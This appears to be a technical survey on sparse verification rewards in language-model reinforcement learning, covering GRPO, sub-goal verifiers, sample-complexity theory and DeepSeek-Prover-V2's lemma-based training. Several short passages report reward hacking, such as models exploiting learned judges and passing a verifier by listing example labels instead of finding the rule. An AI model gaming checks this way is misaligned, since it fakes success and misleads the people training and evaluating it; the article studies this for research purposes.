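# Sparse verification signals in language model training, and verifiable sub-goals as a source of denser feedback

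## Why a single check at the end gives little to learn from

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, mainly to improve performance on mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools. Very often the score comes from a program that checks only the final result. This works well on problems that the model already solves some of the time. On harder problems nearly every attempt fails, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. One proposed remedy is to use verifiable sub-goals, which are intermediate results that a program can check separately, such as a lemma in a proof or one required feature of a program.

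### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. A verifier then checks whether the result is correct. It may compare the number in a marked box with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or run the code on test cases for a programming problem. A reward based only on this check is called an outcome reward, and is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The model is called the policy because it chooses actions, which here are tokens. A policy update raises the probability of tokens from rollouts that did better than expected and lowers it for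 tokens from the rest. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that generating rollouts takes most of the time in this loop, because it is the only stage that runs one token at a time. The number of rollouts is therefore a fair measure of how long training takes, and a rollout that leads to no update is almost entirely wasted.

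### Why programs replaced learned judges

Earlier systems took their rewards from human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for this stage of training, replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), developers no longer have to collect preferences or train a model on them, and they avoid the subjectivity of human ratings.

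The Chinese developer DeepSeek also favours rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) dropped learned judges of both answers and steps from its reasoning tasks, because models learned to exploit them in large-scale training and retraining the judges took a lot of computation. The R1-Zero version learned from answer checks and test cases, plus a reward for correct formatting, with 16 rollouts per question. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

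Program checks are harder to fool than learned judges, but they can fail too. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, describe models that passed a verifier by listing each example's label instead of finding the general rule, as the task required. Even a perfect verifier may rarely give a positive signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, notes that verifiable rewards are less noisy than learned ones, but that when positive signals are rare, training resembles the estimation of rare events.

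### GRPO and groups without a signal

"Better than expected" needs an expectation. The difference between what a rollout earned and what one would have expected is its advantage, and it sets the direction and size of the update. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gets the expectation from a critic, a second model about as large as the first that learns to predict the eventual reward from a partial attempt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same problem and compares each one with the rest:

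A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one rollout in eight is correct, it is reinforced more strongly, with an advantage of about +2.65, while each of the others gets about −0.38.

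Now suppose all eight fail, or all eight succeed. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group gives no direction for updating the model. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this in different ways. *TRCA* (2026), a training method for agents, sets the advantage to zero, while the training procedure in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) discards the group.

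How often this happens depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all G rewards agree as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A model that gets each step right half the time has a success chance of p = 1/1,024 on a task of ten independent steps. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that all fail is (1,023/1,024)^8, or about 99.2%, and the chance that all succeed is negligible. Only about one group in 128 contains both a success and a failure. The other 127 groups, or 1,016 rollouts, don't change the model. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups carry a signal when the success chance is between 0.2 and 0.8.

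Larger groups do not solve the problem. Doubling the group size to 16 doubles the chance of a signal here, but it also doubles the number of rollouts. Some methods keep sampling until the group holds at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, which is 1,024 at p = 1/1,024. The paper also warns that reports on such methods usually count only the learning steps, although there may be several times as many sampling steps. Efficiency comparisons between methods therefore depend on which steps are counted.

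One can also measure the loss in bits, the unit of information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the standard formula for the information in a yes-or-no result, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A rollout gives the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and only about 0.011 bits when it succeeds 1 time in 1,024. Longer attempts give less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers pass/fail tasks that take more than a million tokens, where even a 50% success rate yields less than one bit per million tokens.

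*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that this kind of training keeps succeeding even though its rewards carry so little information. Part of the answer must be that a bit count gives an upper limit on what the rewards can convey, but doesn't measure how useful each bit is. The model's initial success rate also matters. On a problem with a 15.6% chance of success, R1-Zero's initial average on AIME, a group of 16 attempts would include both successes and failures about 93% of the time. Sparse rewards become a serious problem only when the chance of success is far lower.

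This happens in real runs. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found that 85% of groups produced no update at the worst point of training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, prompts labeled "unlearnable" contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, against 5.26 for easy prompts. When the hard prompts did contribute, GRPO's division by the standard deviation made their updates about 17% larger relative to those from easy prompts, so that division is a poor explanation for their slow progress. A model can still learn from a sparse signal, however. Verma describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics with zero reward on 70% of the steps. The run looked so broken that Verma wrote the order to stop it, but the model was learning steadily on the steps where the rollouts' rewards differed.

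### Exploration and credit assignment

People often use "sparse reward" for two different problems. In the exploration problem, no attempt succeeds, so there is nothing to reinforce. In the credit assignment problem, some attempts succeed and others fail, but the reward does not show which steps were responsible. A method may reduce one problem without affecting the other.

Zero-reward problems, those on which every sampled rollout fails, are exploration problems. Whether a problem counts as zero-reward depends on the model and the number of rollouts sampled. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/1,024, pass@8 is below 1% and pass@1,024 is about 63%, so the same problem can look hopeless with 8 rollouts and feasible with 1,024. If p = 0, more sampling doesn't help.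 *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems with pass@G near zero the "dead zone". On the paper's hard problems, ordinary GRPO reached a pass@16 of only about 35%. The paper's method gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that beginning until the model sometimes completes the solution correctly.

Credit assignment is easiest to see in a short example. A shop sells pens at 3 dollars each, and a customer who buys 14 gets 10% off. What does the customer pay? One rollout goes:

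1. 14 × 3 = 42
2. 10% of 42 is 4.4
3. 42 − 4.4 = 37.6

The correct answer is 37.8, and the slip is in line 2, which should give 4.2. The verifier compares 37.6 with 37.8 and returns 0. If the group has one other rollout, and it is correct, the failed rollout has an advantage of −1. GRPO with an outcome reward applies that advantage to every token in the failed rollout, so the correct multiplication in line 1 is penalized as much as the slip.

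Some of this evens out over many rollouts. Line 1 also occurs in the successful rollout, where it receives +1, so on average the penalty falls on the mistake. But this averaging takes many samples, and longer attempts require more. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) puts attempts at roughly 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 100,000 to 500,000 or more for agents that use tools over many turns. If such an agent fails because of one wrong tool call in turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass/fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

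A wrong method that happens to give the right answer is a worse problem. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. The verifier returns 1, and the update makes the model more likely to use this method. More samples of the same problem will not correct the error, because the method gives the right answer every time. Only other problems can expose it, such as 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

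Mang and colleagues sorted such cases from a small model trained with outcome rewards into six types. Some are minor, such as a sign error that doesn't affect the answer because the question asks for an absolute value. In a "miracle step", the correct answer appears after a derivation that does not lead to it. The problem persists in larger models. On 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers had rested on faulty reasoning, GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them by faulty reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them by faulty reasoning. The questions were deliberately chosen as hard cases, so these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

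*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) shows that offering only a few answer options also makes accidental successes more likely. With four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, so a group of attempts can have a seemingly useful mix of right and wrong answers while the updates reinforce guesses. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that on some hard problems, the reasoning behind correct answers remained flawed and did not effectively improve during training. A nonzero success rate is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

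Better credit assignment cannot reinforce a strategy the model has never tried. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on small grid-world games and found that finer credit assignment did not help when the model settled on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering the intended one.

### Outcome and process supervision: some history

Feedback on steps predates the term RLVR and began with human labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers (outcome supervision) with feedback on the reasoning (process supervision) for grade-school mathematics. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers. But among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4% had a faulty step when they came from the best model trained directly on final-answer correctness,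 compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions to harder problems. These labels located the first mistake in a wrong solution, whereas an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. A reward model trained on the step labels picked out a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and beat one trained on final answers. This is a strong result about choosing among finished solutions, but Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them. Their experiment therefore leaves open whether step feedback reduces the number of rollouts that such training needs.

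DeepSeek-R1 later rejected learned judges, including those that score individual steps. A learned model that scores steps, usually called a process reward model, can still be exploited, though learned and estimated step scores remain in use where no exact check is available. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is good, from a programmatic check, which computes whether the step meets a stated condition.

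### Three uses of a checkable sub-goal

A local verifier checks one sub-goal rather than the whole task. Training can use one in three ways, which address different parts of the problem.

One use of sub-goals is to train on them as separate problems. If a theorem is out of reach, the model can attempt one of its lemmas, with a separate group of rollouts and a different success chance, p. The reward can still be a plain 0 or 1 at the end of the attempt, but the change in p directly addresses exploration. However, a person or system has to propose the lemmas, and a model that can prove each of them may still fail to combine them into a proof of the theorem.

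Another option is to run the checks inside a single attempt at the full task, so that rewards arrive earlier. DeepSeekMath included a similar version of GRPO, though its step scores came from a learned model. It normalizes all the step rewards in the group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. In the pen problem, a local verifier that checks the arithmetic of each line would give the failed rollout rewards of 1, 0, 1 and the successful one 1, 1, 1. The advantages in the failed rollout are then −1.34 for line 1, −1.79 for line 2 and +0.45 for line 3. Line 2, which contains the mistake, now has the most negative advantage. Line 1 is also negative because its sum includes line 2's reward, but the same line has +1.34 in the successful rollout and the two cancel. Line 3 has a small positive advantage because it subtracts correctly from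 a wrong number, so step rewards can reinforce work inside a failed attempt.

The last way to use sub-goals is to count how many requirements the finished result meets. Suppose a program has five requirements, and four rollouts meet 0, 1, 1 and 3 of them. An all-or-nothing reward gives four zeros and no update. Partial credit gives 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which GRPO turns into advantages of about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61, so the group provides a training signal even though no rollout succeeded. However, every token in the best rollout receives +1.61, including the tokens in the two parts that do not work.

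Counting requirements makes the reward values finer, though in the program example the whole reward still came at the end. A finer value can rank attempts that would otherwise tie, which helps when complete successes are rare, but it does not locate the fault within an attempt. Checking lines makes the rewards arrive earlier, though each check in the pen example still returned only 0 or 1. An earlier reward narrows down where things went right or wrong, and it may also separate failed attempts from one another if they differ at some checkpoint. Both methods depend on some rollout reaching a sub-goal that others miss. If every rollout meets the same requirements, the rewards are identical and the advantages are zero again. Verma also warns that graded rewards give the model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

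## How many samples sub-goals can save in theory

For a task like the earlier ten-step example, where a model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, one can calculate exactly how many samples sub-goals save. The number depends on whether the trainer can continue from a verified step or can only reward it.

### A chain of steps

Take a task of n steps. The model gets each step right with probability p, provided the earlier steps were right, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. A full attempt then succeeds with probability p^n. If the verifier checks only the final result, the average number of full attempts before one passes is

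1/p^n

Each attempt runs to its end, so the cost in steps is n/p^n. Now suppose a local verifier checks each step as soon as the model has written it. After a mistake, the sampler throws away that step alone and tries again from the last correct one. Each step takes 1/p tries on average, so the whole chain takes

n/p

step attempts. With p = 1/2 and n = 10, checking only the end costs 1,024 attempts, or 10,240 steps. Checking each step and resuming costs 20 steps. At n = 20 the figures are about 21 million steps and 40.

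Most of this saving comes from keeping the verified steps, and much less from stopping early. Suppose the local verifier stops an attempt at its first mistake, but the sampler must then start over. Completing all the steps is then equivalent to tossing a coin until ten heads come up in a row, which takes 2,046 tosses on average. Stopping early therefore saves a factor of five, and keeping the verified steps saves a further factor of about 100.

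The checks can also be further apart. With a check after every k steps, the process takes n/p^k steps in total, which in the example is 40 for k = 2 and 320 for k = 5. Uneven spacing raises the total. If a stretch of three steps is followed by a stretch of seven, the total is 920 instead of the 320 for two stretches of five, and nearly all of it comes from the longer stretch. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of outcomes needed to judge whether a particular step was good. If every stage of a process blurs the evidence at the same rate, evenly spaced checkpoints make the hardest step as easy to judge as possible.

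The example also favors sub-goals by making every step equally hard. Suppose instead that nine steps succeed 90% of the time and the tenth succeeds once in a thousand tries. Checking only the end now takes about 2,580 attempts, or 25,800 steps, while checking each step takes about 1,010 steps. The saving is 26-fold instead of 512-fold, and about 1,000 of those 1,010 steps are attempts at the hard step. Sub-goals therefore save much less when most of the difficulty stays in one step.

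*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a general condition for when training in stages saves samples. The stages together must need fewer samples than learning the task directly, and the saving is exponential if each of K stages needs only about the K-th root of the number that direct learning needs. The even chain meets this second condition exactly, since the tenth root of 1,024 is 2, but the chain with one hard step is far from meeting it.

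### Rewarding progress without resuming

Ordinary GRPO samples whole rollouts and does not go back to repair them. The chance of full success then stays at 1 in 1,024, however many steps the local verifier checks. What changes is the reward. Let each rollout earn the number of steps it got right before its first mistake. Half of the rollouts earn 0, a quarter earn 1, an eighth earn 2, and so on. The chance that all eight rollouts in a group earn the same is

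(1/2)^8 + (1/4)^8 + (1/8)^8 + … ≈ 0.4%

So the rewards differ in about 99.6% of groups, against 0.8% under the outcome reward.

At first, these differences come almost entirely from the early steps. The average rollout gets only one step right before it fails, and only one in 512 reaches step 10 without a mistake. The model therefore has to learn the early steps before the later ones. Suppose training with the prefix reward has raised the success rate of the first five steps to 95% and left the others at 50%. The chance of full success is then 2.4%, and the outcome reward alone would give a signal in 18% of groups, which is enough for ordinary training to start.

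Sub-goals can therefore help with search, learning, or both. Resuming helps with search because it finds a correct solution after 20 step attempts without changing the model, although the trainer can use that solution as an example afterwards. The prefix reward helps with learning, and full solutions stay rare until the updates have had some effect. A system gets both benefits if it samples several candidates for each step, reinforces those that pass, and continues from one of them.

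The reward here stops at the first mistake. This matters because a reward that counted correct steps anywhere in the attempt could be high even when the attempt as a whole is wrong. In Emadi's example of 100 steps at 99% accuracy each, an attempt contains 99 correct steps on average but is correct throughout only 37% of the time.

### From a chain to a tree

Many tasks split into parts that do not form a single sequence. For example, a theorem may need two lemmas, each of which needs two smaller ones. In such a sub-goal tree, a parent is solved only when all its children are solved and a further check confirms that their solutions combine to solve the parent.

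Consider a tree that splits in two at three levels. It has eight leaves to solve and seven places where results must be combined. If the model succeeds at each of these 15 pieces half the time, a single attempt gets everything right once in 32,768 tries. If a verifier checks each piece and the system stores what passes, the expected cost is 30 piece attempts: 16 for the leaves and 14 for the combinations. In general it is

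(number of leaves)/p + (number of combinations)/q

where q is the chance of combining correctly in one try. Leaving out the second kind of check is expensive. With all eight leaves verified and the combinations unchecked, the finished result is right only once in 128 times.

A tree has two advantages over a chain of the same size. Its leaves do not depend on each other, so the system can attempt them in parallel, and a rollout that fails on one leaf can still earn credit for the remaining seven. In a chain, a rollout that fails at step 1 gives no information about step 7, because the model never had the right starting point for it.

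### Where the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the decomposition is correct. If one proposed lemma is false, p is zero for that step and the expected number of attempts is infinite, so in practice the system has to give up at some point and try another plan. Suppose only one plan in ten can work, and the system abandons a plan after 40 step attempts. On average it will try nine bad plans before a good one, which brings the total to about 380 step attempts. That is 19 times the ideal figure, but still far below 10,240. Sub-goals can therefore save many attempts even when most plans fail, as long as the planner sometimes proposes a workable one.

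The independence assumption can fail when the model has the same blind spot on every attempt. Suppose it succeeds at each step 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the other half. The average step success rate is still 50%, but a ten-step chain with resumption now takes an average of about 56 step attempts instead of 20. Across the whole set, 17% of full attempts now succeed, nearly all of them on the easy half. The average success rate can therefore make sub-goals look unnecessary even though the model would almost never solve the hard half without them.

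The benefit of drawing more rollouts has a similar limit. Emadi calculates that rollouts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ are equivalent, when averaged, to at most 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, even a thousand rollouts are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

Finally, the local verifier may be wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct step but also 10% of wrong ones. With p = 1/2, it accepts 50 correct steps and 5 wrong ones out of every 100, so an accepted step is right 91% of the time. A chain of ten accepted steps is entirely right only (10/11)^10, or 39%, of the time. Yet the search looks slightly more efficient if we count accepted steps, because ten acceptances take about 18 attempts instead of 20.

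A sound check at the end undoes much of the harm from false passes. If the system discards each failed chain and starts over, it needs about 47 step attempts on average. But the same step checker does far more harm on hard steps. At p = 0.1, wrong candidates are so common that an accepted step is right only 53% of the time, and a ten-step chain passes the final check about once in 600 tries. The false-pass rate has to be small compared with p, which is smallest on the problems where sub-goals are most wanted. Rejecting correct steps does much less harm. At p = 0.5, a checker that rejects 10% of them raises the expected number of attempts from 20 to about 22.

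*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies learned step verifiers, whose errors can grow as they guide a model through a long answer. It proves that, under its model of those errors, a form of backtracking avoids this growth. The sampler occasionally erases accepted text rather than starting over, so it can undo an early step that the verifier wrongly passed.

### Can a learner do without step labels?

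Besides searching for solutions, a learner can compare many finished attempts and infer from their results which steps were good. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts. The record shows a reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. They prove that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon H, the number of steps. Such a factor might be H or H³, as opposed to 2^H.

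The method behind the proof is simple. The learner fits a model of the step rewards so that its predicted totals match the recorded ones, and then passes these estimates to any algorithm that expects step rewards. It is like working out the price of each item in a shop from the totals on many receipts. One might overprice the bread and underprice the milk and still get a total right, but receipts that combine the items differently will expose the error. In the theorem, the different combinations come from attempts that reach the same situation by different routes. For N recorded attempts, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

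H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The important term is C, which measures how well the data cover the behaviour of the policy in question. For each combination of a situation and an action, divide how often that policy produces it by how often it occurs in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. In plain words, the recorded attempts must already contain, reasonably often, every situation and every move that a good policy would produce.

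This assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. When a model writes one token at a time, the "situation" is the entire text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a method for learning from preferences, that covering situations then amounts to covering whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder. In the ten-step chain, if the situation were only the number of the current step, a perfect policy would take the right action twice as often as it appears in the data, and C would be 2. If the situation is the full text, the correct final step appears in one attempt in 1,024, and C is 1,024. On a problem where the model never gets some step right, C is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. On zero-reward problems, C is infinite or very large.

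The theorem also uses "outcome" to mean a sum of step rewards, so an attempt with seven good steps can score higher than one with three. A pass/fail verifier gives both attempts zero if both fail. Pass/fail rewards could fit the theorem if the whole reward were placed on the last step. But every earlier step would then get zero, however good it was, and the process record would contain nothing that the outcome record lacks. The comparison would therefore leave out the information that a local verifier adds.

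Ren and Xie (2026) treat the two senses separately in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* For summed rewards, they find that a learner that sees only the totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy. The known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε², so having only totals adds a factor of H, which no algorithm can avoid.

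Ren and Xie then consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, as in this section's chain. They prove that a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when each situation and action is well covered (C at most 2). Their construction behaves like a combination lock with two positions on each dial. If the learner sees only whether the lock opens, almost every recorded attempt is an uninformative failure. Under their bound, the learner needs at least 256 attempts for H = 10, and 268 million for H = 30, before the expected shortfall can fall below 1/8. If each dial also showed whether its position was correct, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

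This is a worst case, in which the learner has no information about which positions are likely. A pretrained language model usually has some, and what it learns on easier problems can carry over to harder ones. Ren and Xie also describe conditions under which the number of samples needed becomes polynomial again even though the outcome is not a sum. One is, roughly, that different step rewards must lead to noticeably different outcomes in the data, which fails on a zero-reward problem because every outcome is the same.

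Both results concern fixed data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own attempts, as a language model does in RLVR. Under a similar coverage condition, outcome feedback is again almost as good as step feedback. But they also construct a two-step task on which the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback is exponential in d, the number of parameters that describe the reward, while step feedback needs only about d²/ε². An exponential gap can therefore arise even without a long chain. Their positive result also relies on an algorithm that searches jointly over reward models and value functions, which they admit is computationally inefficient. GRPO does no such search, so the result is a poor guide to how much GRPO will learn from the same data. Jia and colleagues similarly suspect that the algorithms are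 responsible when practitioners see a gap between outcome and process supervision.

Emadi argues that long reasoning falls outside the coverage regime of Jia and colleagues because C grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In Emadi's model, each later step preserves only a fraction η of the statistical evidence about an earlier one. With η = 0.9 and a modest initial difference between good and bad steps, a million outcomes are enough to judge a step up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32. More data help little, since doubling the outcomes at η = 0.9 extends the limit by fewer than seven steps. A checkpoint restarts the decay. How much this matters for a given model depends on η, which is lower when different lines of reasoning tend to converge.

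### The n/log n separation

A different theoretical claim is that step labels have a definite, moderate advantage. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) concludes that training a verifier for chains of n steps takes about n/ln n times as many labelled solutions with outcome labels as with step labels. For 20 steps, the formula gives 6.7. The thesis calls this figure a measurement in one place, but the ratio it reports from its experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, is 4.8 ± 0.3. The chains in that experiment averaged 14.3 steps, for which the formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after an adjustment for wrong labels.

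A gap of this size is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which shows that the two kinds of supervision are equivalent up to polynomial factors. The factor n/ln n is smaller than n, and the extra factor of H that Ren and Xie found is also polynomial. Jia and colleagues count recorded attempts from which a learner derives a policy, given adequate coverage, whereas Guo counts labelled solutions from which a learner derives a verifier. Guo also requires that different models can reach the same answers by different intermediate steps, because step labels would add no information if the answer determined the steps.

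The evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence for its exact rate. For T examples, the thesis gives error bounds proportional to n ln(T/n)/T with step labels and n ln(T)/T with outcome labels. These differ only by a ratio of logarithms that approaches 1 as T grows, so they do not yield n/ln n. One measurement at one average length also cannot establish how the ratio grows; a rule of n/3 would fit the measured ratio of 4.8 just as well. The experiment does suggest a several-fold saving in solutions at around 14 steps, but not in labels, because each solution with step labels carries about 14 of them. A 4.8-fold reduction in solutions therefore requires about three times as many individual judgements, which adds a lot of work if people supply the labels but little if a program does.

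A verifier can also learn to check steps from outcome labels alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that reason before they judge whether a solution succeeds. If success depends closely on whether each step is right, a model must track the steps to judge accurately, so rewarding accuracy alone favours reasoning that does this. The effect weakens when success depends less on the steps, for example when wrong steps often lead to right answers.

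### Starting partway through a solution

If attempts never reach the later steps, the trainer can start them there. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with worked solutions in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. The model first receives nearly all of a correct solution and has to finish it. The starting point then moves back towards the question. In the ten-step chain, a model that receives nine correct steps succeeds half the time. Once it has mastered the last step, it can start with only eight correct steps and again succeed about half the time. Xi and colleagues argue that learning time therefore grows linearly with the number of steps rather than exponentially. The reward still comes only from the final answer, so the method needs no local verifier, but it needs a complete correct solution for every problem.

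Xi and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and inference, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and typically five or six starting points per solution. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 4.1 points on average. But the linear-time argument describes the version that moved strictly from one stage to the next, and that version was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its performance dropped at each change of stage, and they suspect that the model had overfitted to the easy early stages. The larger gain came from mixing all the starting points throughout training. They compared final accuracy but did not measure how many rollouts each method needed to reach the same accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence for starting from intermediate states, but it gives little evidence about whether doing so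 reduces training time from exponential to linear.

The later paper *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) adjusts the revealed portion separately for each problem. Its models learned to solve problems that neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on solutions could solve even partially. This is closer to the case where the calculation predicts a large saving in samples, because ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce.

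### What counts as a sample

"Fewer samples" can refer to several quantities, and the savings in the same experiment can differ greatly depending on which one is counted. The table is for the ten-step chain with p = 1/2 and an assumed 100 tokens per step.

| Quantity | Check only the end | Check each step and resume |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1 | 1, or 10 if each step counts as a problem |
| Rollouts | 1,024 full attempts | 20 one-step attempts |
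| Tokens generated | 1,024,000 | 2,000 |
| Verifier calls | 1,024 | 20 |
| Decompositions to write | 0 | 1 |

The saving is 51-fold in rollouts and 512-fold in tokens because the rollouts differ in length. Verifier calls add little compute when the check compares two numbers, but they can take most of the compute when each one runs a long test suite. The number of calls need not fall in proportion to tokens. For example, a run that samples whole rollouts and rewards the correct prefix uses the same number of tokens per rollout but more checks.

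Another measure is the number of optimizer steps, or updates to the model's weights. The search in the table involves no such steps, and in training the step count leaves out any rollouts that the method discards. A claim that sub-goals speed up learning is clearest when stated in terms of the total number of tokens generated to reach a fixed score on the original task, including failed and discarded attempts.

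The overhead of writing the decomposition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a planning model uses 50,000 tokens to find a good set of sub-goals. In the chain above, that is small compared with the roughly one million tokens the sub-goals save. But if the model already gets each step right 90% of the time, completing the chain takes about 29 steps when only the end is checked and 11 when each step is checked. The sub-goals then save fewer than 2,000 tokens, far less than the plan used, unless many rollouts can share it.

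## Formal proofs: lemmas checked one by one (DeepSeek-Prover-V2)

Formal mathematics comes close to the ideal conditions assumed in the calculations above, because the local verifier makes almost no mistakes and a lemma that passes once never needs proving again. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof and accepts or rejects it, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Most proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already proved in Lean.

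Lean can also check unfinished work. The keyword `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. This sketch is about two real numbers that add up to 2:

```lean
theorem two_squares (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2 := by
  have h1 : (a + b)^2 = 4 := by sorry
  have h2 : (a - b)^2 ≥ 0 := by sorry
  nlinarith [h1, h2]
```

The last line derives the theorem from the two claims. Adding them gives 2a² + 2b² ≥ 4, and halving that gives the theorem. Lean checks this derivation while `h1` and `h2` are still unproved, and warns that the file contains `sorry`. Both are easy to prove. `h1` follows by substituting 2 for a + b, and `h2` holds because the square of a real number is never negative. Adding these two proofs completes the whole proof. In the sub-goal tree of the previous section, the last line is the check that the parts combine. Here that check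 comes first, so a system can confirm that its lemmas are sufficient before trying to prove them.

Since `sorry` lets any statement through, a final check has to exclude it. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for Lean proofs, counts a problem as solved only if the original statement is unchanged and `sorry` does not appear in Lean's list of everything the proof assumes, which also covers the lemmas it relies on.

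### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 trains on lemmas

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which DeepSeek released in April 2025, starts from the sparse-reward problem. First, DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, works through the theorem in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch like the one above. It leaves out the details because general models struggled to write complete Lean proofs. A prover with 7 billion parameters, which takes much less compute to run, then attempts each lemma. It may assume earlier lemmas, so it could use `h1` when proving `h2`. If it proves every lemma, the pipeline inserts the proofs into the sketch to complete the proof of the theorem.

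The pipeline uses these results for training in two ways. First, it turns them into worked examples. Ren and colleagues selected theorems that the small prover could not prove in one piece, but whose lemmas it had all proved. They joined each complete proof to the reasoning DeepSeek-V3 had used to plan it, which produced only hundreds of examples. This method uses the resumed search described in the previous section to produce training data.

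DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also treats the lemmas as new, easier problems. Each lemma comes in two versions, one that assumes the earlier lemmas and one that does not. Both go into expert iteration, a loop in which the current prover attempts the unsolved problems, Lean checks the attempts, and the next prover trains on the proofs that passed.

The last training stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each round takes 256 theorems and samples 32 proofs of each. A complete proof that Lean accepts gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets 0. A rollout that proves four of its five lemmas therefore gets the same reward as one that proves none.

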